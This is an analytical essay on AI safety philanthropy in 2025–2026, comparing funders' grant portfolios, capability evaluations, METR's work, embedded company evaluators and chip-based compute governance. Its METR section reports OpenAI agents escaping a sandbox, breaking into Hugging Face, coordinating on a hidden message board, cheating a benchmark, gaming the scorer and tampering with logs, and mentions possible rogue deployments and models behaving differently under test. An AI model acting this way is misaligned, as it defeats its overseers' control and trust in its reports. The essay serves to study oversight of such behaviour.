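Open Philanthropy listed two grants to GovAI in February 2025 worth $3.4 million together, about four and a half times SFF's recommendation. Three funders can claim to have supported Timaeus, but this overlap is looser because they paid at different times and for different things. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising post from Manifund, describes how four people with Manifund budgets gave the research group its first $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which then received its grant from Coefficient Giving.

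The four grantees shared with Coefficient Giving received $2.3 million, or 7% of SFF's round, but this probably understates the overlap by a lot. In May 2026, Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade Research, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Another commenter replied that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of them. SFF funded all but Apollo in 2025. If "almost all" means at least four of the five, the shared portion of SFF's round rises to between 11% and 14%. A full match against Coefficient Giving's 232 grants would raise it further, possibly by several times.

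Coefficient Giving's account of its three categories names ten organisations or projects. Only RAND and MATS also appear on SFF's 2025 list, which leaves out Redwood, Epoch AI, BlueDot and five others. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants in 2025, totalling $7.08 million. About three-quarters of that money went to its three largest grants, all to organisations that aren't on SFF's list. A single year's grants may understate the overlap, though, because a funder might have supported the same group the year before.

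The lists also allow a comparison by kind of grant. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum, 86% of SFF's round went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. A hand count of SFF's list, limited to groups whose work is easy to classify, gives more detail:

| Kind of grant | Grantees | Amount | Share of the round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy advocacy and campaigning | AI Policy Institute, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Secure AI Project | $4.9 million | 14% |
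| Fellowships, courses and career support | PIBBSS, Tarbell, ILINA, Singapore AI Safety Hub, MATS, AI Safety Camp and four smaller grantees | $3.4 million | 10% |
| Biosecurity | SecureDNA, SecureBio, Panoplia | $2.3 million | 7% |
| Theoretical alignment research led by individuals | Sam Eisenstat, John Wentworth, David Lorell, James Payor | $1.3 million | 4% |
| Evaluations | METR | $0.5 million | 2% |

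These rows cover just over a third of the money. The rest went mostly to think tanks, forecasting groups and research teams that could fit several rows, and others might sort the borderline cases differently. Still, advocacy received more than training in these rows, the reverse of what Muehlhauser described at Open Philanthropy. SFF's largest grant, $2.0 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of how advanced AI could develop.

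The two funders also differ on funding theoretical work. Open Philanthropy's technical call set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for new long-shot approaches to aligning superintelligence, and advised applicants to avoid both if they had other options. Tallinn's money supported four people doing work close to that description. He has also published a list of measures he wants to support, including speed limits, certification of data centres, liability laws and off-switches.

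### What Good Ventures will not fund

Funders' portfolios differ partly for reasons unrelated to which danger each funder fears most. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff would make, such as grants to conservative groups that, according to Coefficient Giving's published account, might do useful work on AI policy but aren't a good fit for the foundation. Muehlhauser confirmed in 2024 that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy, although he said the boundary was fuzzy and might move. His team recommended such grants to other donors. SFF has funded at least one right-of-centre group, recommending $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation in 2025.

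People disagreed about how much this matters. A critic in the same discussion argued that groups on the right lose a great deal, because Good Ventures supplies nearly all the money Coefficient Giving influences and the other donors decline most of what it sends them. Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures' share was smaller, at least for his own team. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available, but that years of searching had turned up only a few proposals worth funding. Neither side could show the rejected proposals, which would have helped settle the matter. The critic also worried that staff who must keep a good relationship with one main donor will tend to judge a grant less favourably when that donor dislikes it.

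Grantees' preferences also limit the overlap. Policy groups benefit from donors who suit their political setting, so a group working on European policy wants European funders. Some grantees want no connection with AI companies. Tuna and Moskovitz have had several such connections, including $30 million for OpenAI's non-profit in 2017 and a stake in Anthropic. According to Forbes India, they moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle to dispel any appearance of a conflict. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said that by default it and Good Ventures would donate their equity in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit that pools money from more than a dozen donors, goes further and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

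These exclusions push Good Ventures towards grants that few people object to, such as fellowships, courses and basic research, which also suit any threat model. A large training budget could therefore reflect uncertainty about the threats, a wish to avoid partisan advocacy, or both. When SFF supports a conservative think tank and Good Ventures doesn't, an outsider can infer very little about whether they rank the dangers differently.

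### Other explanations for the overlap

Funders who rank the threats alike would choose many of the same grants without any hedging. The best available evidence on this is a survey that the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, sent to attendees in February. Of the 59 leaders and thinkers in the field who let the organisers publish their answers, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take over, an idea close to power concentration. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average answer was +0.78, compared with −0.14 for preventing takeover by misaligned AI.

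That second average combines people who expected AGI by 2032, who leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, with people who expected it later, who leaned clearly towards spending less. The timing of AGI therefore looks like a crux for this group, and grants that help on either timeline would let both sides avoid arguing about it. The question was also about where additional money should go, so someone could rank loss of control first and still want new money to go elsewhere because others already fund work on it. Near agreement that power concentration deserves more money therefore doesn't show agreement on the whole ranking.

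The sample was also narrow. One critic estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and complained that many had read memos promoting the human-takeover concern before they answered. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos and that the field's leaders held a wide range of views. Some attendees were not funders, and some funders were presumably absent. The survey is evidence that funders rank one threat similarly, but it gives reason to doubt that they do so for another.

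A shortage of organisations could also produce overlap. If only a few groups can use several million dollars well, every large funder will find them. Summit attendees broadly agreed that a lack of talent, not money, limited the field. But small projects are plentiful. When grantmaking.ai, a public database of funding opportunities, ran a $1 million round in 2026, it received 581 applications and funded 33. The average grant was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving in 2025, $390,000 at SFF and, up to November 2026, $7,000 at BlueDot, which began to make grants at scale that year. Large funders have few organisations to which they can make large grants, while funders of small projects have enough options to choose very different ones.

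Even so, a shortage of grantees doesn't explain why the well-known ones still need money. When Alexander asked why Coefficient Giving hadn't filled the gaps at his five organisations, Muehlhauser gave four general reasons. A grantee may be trying to diversify its funders, may only recently have found a use for more money, may be waiting for staff time, or may be able to use more money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. In the first three cases, another funder's gift creates overlap that has nothing to do with risk rankings. The fourth suggests a difference in judgement, because the other funder rates the value of additional money there more highly than Coefficient Giving does.

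Matching is a more direct cause of overlap. Many grantees want no single donor to supply more than a minority of their budget, so a dollar from another donor can let Good Ventures add about a dollar. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match and has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches too. In 2025, SFF began making matching pledges, which grantees can collect only after raising money elsewhere. These pledges made up $9.7 million, or 28%, of that year's round, and applicants who accepted them got a boost in their evaluations.

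A match has much the same effect as the deal between A and B in the worked example. If A's dollar to the general grant brings a matching dollar that B would otherwise have spent on something A values less, A can prefer the general grant without changing its view of the dangers, even when its favourite specialised grant is worth slightly more.

The table of shared grantees suggests that matching explains part of the overlap. Matching pledges made up 92% of SFF's recommendation for GovAI and 75% for Timaeus, but only 2% for RAND's centre and none for MATS or the Simon Institute. Tallinn was therefore willing to fund the last three regardless of what others gave.

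Donors share advisers as well. Coefficient Giving passes proposals to other donors and directs some of those donors to pooled funds run by Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. The donors decline most of its suggestions, but Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that his organisation had helped to move tens of millions of dollars of other people's money in a year. Coefficient Giving claims that it can usually find outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. If so, its advice reduces overlap when donors fund what Good Ventures can't, and increases it when they respond to a match by funding the same grantees.

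The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also advises other donors. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommended amounts beyond what Tallinn would give, to help the same pool of applicants find more donors.

The evaluators overlap as well. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares evaluated grants for SFF in 2025 and then joined the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders give together. Alexander did the same after SFF's 2026 round. JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, and Michael Belinsky left that programme in July 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation. Shared evaluators may disagree with one another, and SFF's panels often do. But when two funders back the same grantee on the same person's advice, outsiders may mistake that person's opinion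 for two independent ones.

Some organisations that appear to be separate funders also pass on money from other funders. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, then transferred its career grants programme to BlueDot with more money to run it. A researcher with a BlueDot grant may therefore be spending money that originally came from Good Ventures.

### The money arriving in 2026

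If the general grants run out as budgets grow, the portfolios should separate, and 2026 is a good year to look for this because budgets grew so much. Manifund's estimates, many of them guesses from public information, are as follows:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated focus within AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks from AI |
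| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biological and cyber defences, model safety, young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Depends partly on the donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Safety work in Asia and Europe, international cooperation |
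| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Survival and flourishing; most grants reduce existential risk |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Depends on its funders and evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Urgent gaps |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10 million | Six areas, from loss of control to AI's gradual effects on people |
| EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | New projects in technical safety, governance and field-building |

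Coefficient Giving's share of all the money Manifund lists falls from about 72% to 54%, although some money appears in two rows. The table also counts the $1 billion as AI spending. In May 2026, Muehlhauser said he expected Good Ventures to give around that much for AI, but Manifund's notes describe $1 billion for catastrophic risks more broadly, which could include pandemics.

By mid-October, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed $287 million in 2026 grants. Three announced but unlisted grants bring the total to about $527 million. Of that, $160 million went to Resolution and more than $70 million, over two years, to Redwood Research. Both work mainly on loss of control, and together they account for about 44% of the money. This fits the prediction about larger budgets, in which a funder makes the best general grants first and then moves on to specialised ones. Another plausible reason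 is that Open Philanthropy has been catching up after being slow, as it said in its 2024 review, to act on the view that better AI was making technical safety research more productive. Either way, these grants show more about the funder's priorities than another round of fellowships would.

Coefficient Giving's search for new organisations is less specific. Project Tailwind, which it launched in September, offers founders $200,000 to more than $200 million to start AI safety organisations. It lists the projects it wants, and applicants have to address catastrophic risks from AI, but they can choose any threat model. In May, Muehlhauser had given examples of missing organisations, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, specialised auditors and technology for verifying agreements. Most of these would help against several dangers, so the supply of general grants may not have run out,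 and Project Tailwind may be increasing it.

Several other funders chose themes that differ from Coefficient Giving's mix. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, includes the welfare of AI systems and cooperation among them, which the four threat models barely touch. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million from Astralis and Macroscopic for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. It mentions roles for these countries as independent evaluators and as neutral parties for verifying agreements. The GTR fund, backed by €50 million from the German investor Jan Beckers, takes the broadest approach. Its announcement lists loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons, power concentration, international agreements and gradual effects on human development, without ranking them.

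The OpenAI Foundation leans towards misuse risks, with separate work on defences against biological and cyber attacks. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but it had not published the recipients by 1 November. Its wealth comes largely from a stake in OpenAI, so it would be useful to compare its recipients with those of funders who refuse AI company money.

EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund looks for grantees differently, by accepting applications from anyone at any time. EA Funds expects this to turn up projects that nobody had thought to ask for, and argues that someone has to make the first small grants before organisations exist that can use large ones. This approach might produce a different portfolio, but the fund had published no grants by November. Its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, is putting most of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons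 alongside Tallinn and Moskovitz.

Tallinn and Moskovitz, whose money dominated the field in 2025 through separate channels, now give some of their money through the same funding rounds. Moskovitz joined SFF's 2026 main round as a second donor and supplied $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that its panels recommended for 114 organisations. Both men also joined the first round of Lightcone Commons, to which Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other funders matched it.

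Lightcone Commons is meant to let people who want the same projects split the bill fairly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), each funder states how much it values further money for each project, and the funders take turns giving to the best remaining option on their own list. This makes the number of shared grantees a worse measure of agreement. Suppose two funders would each have given $1 million to METR, and instead they give $500,000 each. METR has two funders in both cases, but each funder now has $500,000 left for a grant that the other may dislike. To judge how far they agree, an outsider needs to see the values they entered, which a list of grants doesn't show.

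Much more money may come from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic has already listed its shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the possible giving at $40 billion a year, most of which depends on two listings. New donors could rank the risks differently. But the established funders are likely to receive much of this money. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post by that database's founders, describes these funders as especially suited to larger grants and repeat grantees. If so, the newcomers' money will go to organisations that already have several funders, at least until there are more organisations that can take large grants.

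The new money would also make the funders all depend on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asked how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI, as those of AI company employees obviously are. After such a fall, even funders with quite different portfolios would have to cut their grants at the same time.

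## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Among grants that serve many threat models, those for evaluations are probably the easiest to defend. But knowing what AI systems can do lowers risk only if somebody acts on it, and who would have to act depends on the threat model.

### From a test to lower risk

An evaluation lowers risk only if four steps all succeed. Researchers build a test, such as a set of increasingly difficult hacking problems. They run a model on it, often with tools such as a web browser, and score its attempts. The score reaches someone with the power to respond. That person then acts on it, for example by delaying a release, adding safeguards or writing a rule.

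Building and running tests takes similar staff, software and access, whichever capability they measure. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has released its platform for running evaluations at very large scale, and the users include at least one government unit, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The same platform could run tests of virology or deception, so a funder can pay for it without choosing a threat.

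Getting the result to the right person, and getting that person to act, depend on the threat:

| Threat model | Who needs the result | What they could do | Why they might not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Developers and security agencies | Block dangerous requests, restrict access, fix vulnerable software | Safeguards annoy customers, and a rival may release a similar model without them |
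| Loss of control | Whoever can halt the model's training or its use inside the company | Stop the run, watch the model more closely | The model is valuable and competitors would carry on |
| Power concentration | People outside the group that controls the AI, such as legislators and judges | Pass laws, investigate, refuse to cooperate | The group may keep the result secret |
| Gradual disempowerment | Voters, employers and governments | Keep some decisions in human hands | Each firm loses money by holding back alone |

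All four steps worked in a case from Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), a report by a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, found that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when somebody made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge then gave FAR.AI $500,000, so the charity has some reason to describe the case favourably. The case was also easy because Google received the result, owned the model and gave up very little by fixing it. Evidence that a model might resist correction, by contrast, could require a company to stop using its best product.

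Adding numbers to the worked example shows how much the value of an evaluations grant depends on what happens after the tests are run. Suppose the tests are equally good whichever threat is real, and the grant does 20 units of good per dollar whenever someone acts on the result. If misuse is the real threat, the result reaches the right person 80% of the time and that person acts 50% of the time, so the grant is worth 8 units per dollar. If loss of control is real, the result arrives just as often but the developer acts only 25% of the time, so the grant is worth 4. If power concentration is real, the result reaches a useful person 50% of the time and that person acts 10% of the time, so the grant is worth 1. Funder A, who fears loss of control most, values the grant at 4.8 and prefers it to any specialised grant. Funder B, who fears power concentration most, values it at 4.05 and should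 fund coup research instead. If developers would act on evidence about loss of control only 20% of the time, A's figure drops to 4.44 and A should specialise too.

### What the funded tests measure

In late 2023, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) that would show how close AI agents were to doing consequential work in the real world. Agents are systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. By July 2024 the call had led to $25 million in grants. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted to predict three abilities: outperforming people in occupations that employ much of the workforce, causing large-scale destruction "if aiming to do so", and greatly speeding up research, above all AI research.

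These abilities matter under every threat model, so the call looks neutral among them. For the same reason, the results do little to help funders choose among the threats. Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452, for example, to test how well models do the web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants. A high score suggests that firms could soon hand over more decisions to AI, that a dictator might need fewer officials, and that a rogue system would be more competent. That gives a funder reason to worry more about all three threats, but little reason to move money from one to another.

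Open Philanthropy hoped to settle a disagreement about how soon AI will be powerful, which matters a great deal for the size of a safety budget. It wanted tests on which a high score would make a sceptic take near-term catastrophe more seriously and a low score would reassure someone who was already alarmed. It therefore favoured tasks from real occupations, including some that would take a human expert hours, over video games, whose scores people could interpret however they liked.

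Open Philanthropy's rules for applicants also excluded tests of whether agents reliably refuse harmful requests, and tests of a model's alignment or values. A funder worried about misuse would therefore learn whether a model could help with an attack if it didn't refuse, but not whether its safeguards hold. A funder worried about loss of control would learn whether a system could do damage, but not whether it would try.

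Open Philanthropy considered the risk that better benchmarks would speed up dangerous AI by giving developers a target, but judged that the benefits outweighed it. One grant, of $1,045,620, went to a software-engineering benchmark at Princeton University led by a professor who also builds agents. If faster progress makes loss of control more likely, such a grant has a downside under that threat model that it may not have under the others, although nobody seems to have measured it.

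Tests of specific dangers are easier to match to a threat. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about practical biology, such as reading figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. Its results matter most to people worried about engineered pandemics, but give them only part of what they need, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from enabling a novice to do it. People worried about loss of control learn that a rogue system would know some biology, which is a small part of that threat and probably not the uncertain part. The results are close to useless to people worried about coups, because a model could fail every question and still do the work of soldiers and officials.

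Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, is useful to funders worried about either misuse or loss of control. Criminals could use a model that solves these problems, and an AI system with the same skill could use it to escape the computer its developers had confined it to. Cybench provides little information about power concentration, though a government could use the same skill to hack its opponents.

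The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists finance jointly, chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals and gave them over $5 million. Judging by the titles the Frontier Model Forum published, six deal with biological or cyber attacks or with tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University, for instance, is comparing people's performance in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, which comes closer to measuring misuse than a model's score alone. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is working on loss of control by building monitors to catch agents that scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers didn't give them. No title suggests a test of whether a model would help its owner seize power. This is largely because the calls for proposals named biosecurity and cybersecurity in advance, but a fund whose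 founding donors build the models also has no obvious incentive to look for danger from those donors.

Companies already treat dangerous capabilities as separate subjects. When it launched GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of several risk areas, including prolonged autonomous work, scheming, planning laboratory experiments, and hacking.

### Knowing without acting

In late 2024, a reader of Open Philanthropy's public grant database counted $28 million in technical AI safety grants that year and classed 68% of it, about $19 million, as evaluations and benchmarking. By the same count, other technical grants had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The reader sorted grants mostly by name and acknowledged errors. They worried that the evaluation money would produce an excellent understanding of when frightening AI systems arrive, but wouldn't prevent anyone from building them or lead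 to any action once they exist.

Max Nadeau, who worked on these grants at Open Philanthropy, replied that the total was too low, since two months of the year remained and the website didn't yet show some approved grants. Much of the evaluation money had come through the single call for agent benchmarks. He agreed that evaluations don't create new ways of making AI safe. But he thought that in many plausible futures, evaluation results showing what models can do and how fast they are improving would make people more willing to adopt safeguards, especially costly ones.

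His points about the count are good. A share that depends heavily on one call is weak evidence of a funder's lasting priorities, and the 2025 technical call had a larger expected budget than the whole 2024 count. On the main question, he and the critic disagree about the last step of the chain. Nadeau explains why people might act but not which people, and that affects what to test. A demonstration meant to alarm legislators should be vivid and easy to follow, while a developer deciding whether to stop a training run needs a measurement precise enough to justify stopping it.

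Another objection is that governments now pay for this work, and if public money covers the testing, the next philanthropic dollar should go elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute and a similar US body, CAISI, both test models before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order directing the government to evaluate advanced models for hacking ability before release, and the EU's AI Office was due to gain binding powers over these models in August.

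Founders Pledge replies that the agencies are small and have to subcontract, or rely on outsiders, even to carry out their basic mandates. It gave $200,000 to Apart Research for manipulation tests that the EU office needed before its powers took effect. This is a good case for funding scheming tests and a weaker one for funding hacking tests. The American order is about hacking, so a dollar for hacking tests now adds less than it used to, while scheming tests still depend more on philanthropy. Funders worried about power concentration have a further reason to pay for testing outside government, because the government is one of the groups they want watched.

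Founders Pledge also funded the later steps of the chain, which few evaluation funders seem to do. About a third of the $1.16 million it gave in the first half of 2026 went to protecting and coordinating the institutions that use test results. One grant pays a British think tank to build public support for the country's AI safety work, on the grounds that testing capacity is useless if a government dismantles the body that uses it. Founders Pledge also gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a research group that has written a common format for results, because the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark when testers don't record their conditions.

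In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general ability, which suggests that these benchmarks mostly measure capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. This is less of a problem for LAB-Bench and Cybench, which are supposed to measure capability. But if a model's general ability predicts its biology score fairly well, a funder would learn little more from a new biology benchmark than from existing tests. A more valuable grant would fund research to establish which score means that an ordinary person could use the model to do serious harm.

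### METR in 2026

METR is the best-known evaluator, and its record for 2026 is the best test of whether evaluations lead to action. On its website, METR describes its purpose as finding out whether AI developers "are on track to lose control" of their systems. A grant to METR is therefore mostly a loss-of-control grant, even though funders usually classify it as an evaluations grant. Its supporters include SFF, Longview, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. It accepts free access to AI companies' models but takes no money from the companies. It also refuses donations from the staff of leading AI companies, so the expected surge in giving by Anthropic employees can't reach it directly.

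It has become a large organisation by the standards of the field. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, from $38 million for a joint project with RAND. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. SFF's $0.5 million in 2025 was tiny by comparison, and it is unclear how much the next dollar would add, because METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

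METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the task length at which a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of success. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more (METR (2026)). These tasks soon proved too short. None is longer than 30 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

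Even within the scale, the estimates are very uncertain. METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone often introduces an error of a factor of two in either direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated suspect runs, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it (METR, 2026). Models can also notice that they are being tested and change their behavior.

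METR has responded by relying more on investigations. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, it studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave, and more to real incidents, training methods and the companies' monitoring. This kind of investigation is much more useful than a capability score to a funder worried about loss of control, but less useful to other funders.

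METR also reviews the companies' own risk assessments. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that one part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. The finding was specific and public, but it covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the review could not have changed a decision about the company's most capable system.

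In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This caused more action than any other event that year. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be separate, had used an unauthorised message board. (Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, had run Open Philanthropy's benchmark call.) According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered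 significantly worse than that of human researchers.

The incident supports the critic on one point, since a real break-in seems to have produced more pressure than years of rising benchmark scores. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, citing this break-in among 80 incidents, and OpenAI linked its new programme of outside assessments to commitments it had made under a White House accord on AI safety. The incident also supports Nadeau, because METR gave officials a detailed independent account of the break-in, and its president testified to the Senate about it in September. METR could not have produced that account in six days without the staff, methods and reputation that earlier grants had paid for.

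### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually see a model shortly before its release, with whatever access the company allows. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's. This could improve the later steps of the chain, because an evaluator who sees a problem during training can warn someone while it is still easy to stop.

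NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic's terms create three tiers. METR, which evaluates loss-of-control risks, is in the top tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that evaluates misuse risks, is in the bottom tier. It reviews the chapter of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons and needs approval to publish. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's access later, and there are good reasons to be careful about publishing on pathogens. Still, a dollar given to METR currently buys more access and more freedom to speak than a dollar given to SecureBio, so two funders who both back embedded evaluation could be getting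 quite different things.

OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is narrower in a different way. Apollo Research has placed six people inside OpenAI for four months to check whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and test its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

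All four assignments are about whether models do what OpenAI wants. A model that helped its owner take over a country would pass them all. The evaluators are not at fault, since their subject is loss of control. But a funder worried about power concentration should place very little value on the programme, and might wonder whether it makes a powerful company seem to have more outside supervision than it does.

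Critics say that OpenAI has not kept its promise even on access, which is what it promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears to be much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company chooses which staff Apollo's team may interview. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but holds that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

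Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are a further concern. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to act as an embedded evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators have signed an open letter against such ties. A tester who depends on a company for income is less likely to report bad news, which is a strong argument for philanthropic funding of evaluators under any threat model. This argument concerns only the testers' independence, so funders who accept it must still decide what the testers should look for.

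### Which result, which response, and who decides

Open Philanthropy most explicitly linked tests to action in its 2025 call for better capability evaluations, which offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* points to "if-then commitments", in which companies promise specific actions, such as pausing training, if their systems show certain abilities. A commenter called the companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and argued that no decision could rest on benchmarks like Cybench. The staff member who had posted the call replied that companies weren't the main audience for the results and that voluntary frameworks shouldn't govern these decisions in the long run. The staff member also described benchmarks as useful but imperfect evidence that would have to become harder and more robust before anyone relied on them.

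But if companies aren't the main audience, funders need to agree on who is, and their rankings of threats push them in different directions. A funder who fears misuse may want a dangerous result to trigger restrictions, so that only vetted users get the model. A funder who fears a coup will ask who does the vetting. The American order of June 2026 gives agencies up to 30 days of early access to new models. This allows time to fix vulnerable software, which helps against misuse, but it also gives the state up to a month of exclusive access to the best hacking tools available, which worsens the risk of power concentration. Early access may therefore be a case of sign reversal. For a funder who fears loss of control, even a vetted release may be too late, since the July agents did their damage before any customer had the model. The right response might be to stop training or, as some advocates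 want, to slow AI development generally.

A rule for pausing training needs a trigger that tests can detect. A rule that training must pause once a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours would be unenforceable today, because METR's scale becomes unreliable at 16 hours. A rule based on incidents would be easier to apply, but it would take effect only after something had gone wrong.

Funders could ask an evaluator to write down, before running a test, which result would matter, who would receive it and what the recipient has agreed to do in response. They would then have to choose between letting the company decide what to do, as in most current arrangements, and paying for tests whose results go first to a regulator, a legislature or the public.

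## Compute governance

Control over chips looks useful whichever danger is real, but funders who all support it may want different people in charge. They therefore disagree more often about whether a grant helps or does harm when it funds compute governance than when it funds testing.

### Why chips are a point of control

AI developers need algorithms, data and computing power. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset and send it abroad in seconds, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make chips easier to govern. Governments can detect them, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer. Regulators can count the chips and the operations they perform. Very few firms make them.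 Nvidia designs more than 90% of data-centre graphics processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers in 2020, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would be hard to hide, because it would occupy 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about 39 days at the speed Sastry and colleagues assume. They estimate that AI data-centre chips were only about 1 in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so rules for them needn't apply to phones or laptops.

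The paper had 19 authors, including staff of OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It describes 12 possible policies, from an international chip registry to a joint research project modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory, and says its authors "vary significantly" in their views of which, if any, would be desirable. They could agree that governments can steer AI through chips while disagreeing about which policies governments should adopt.

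### The main tools

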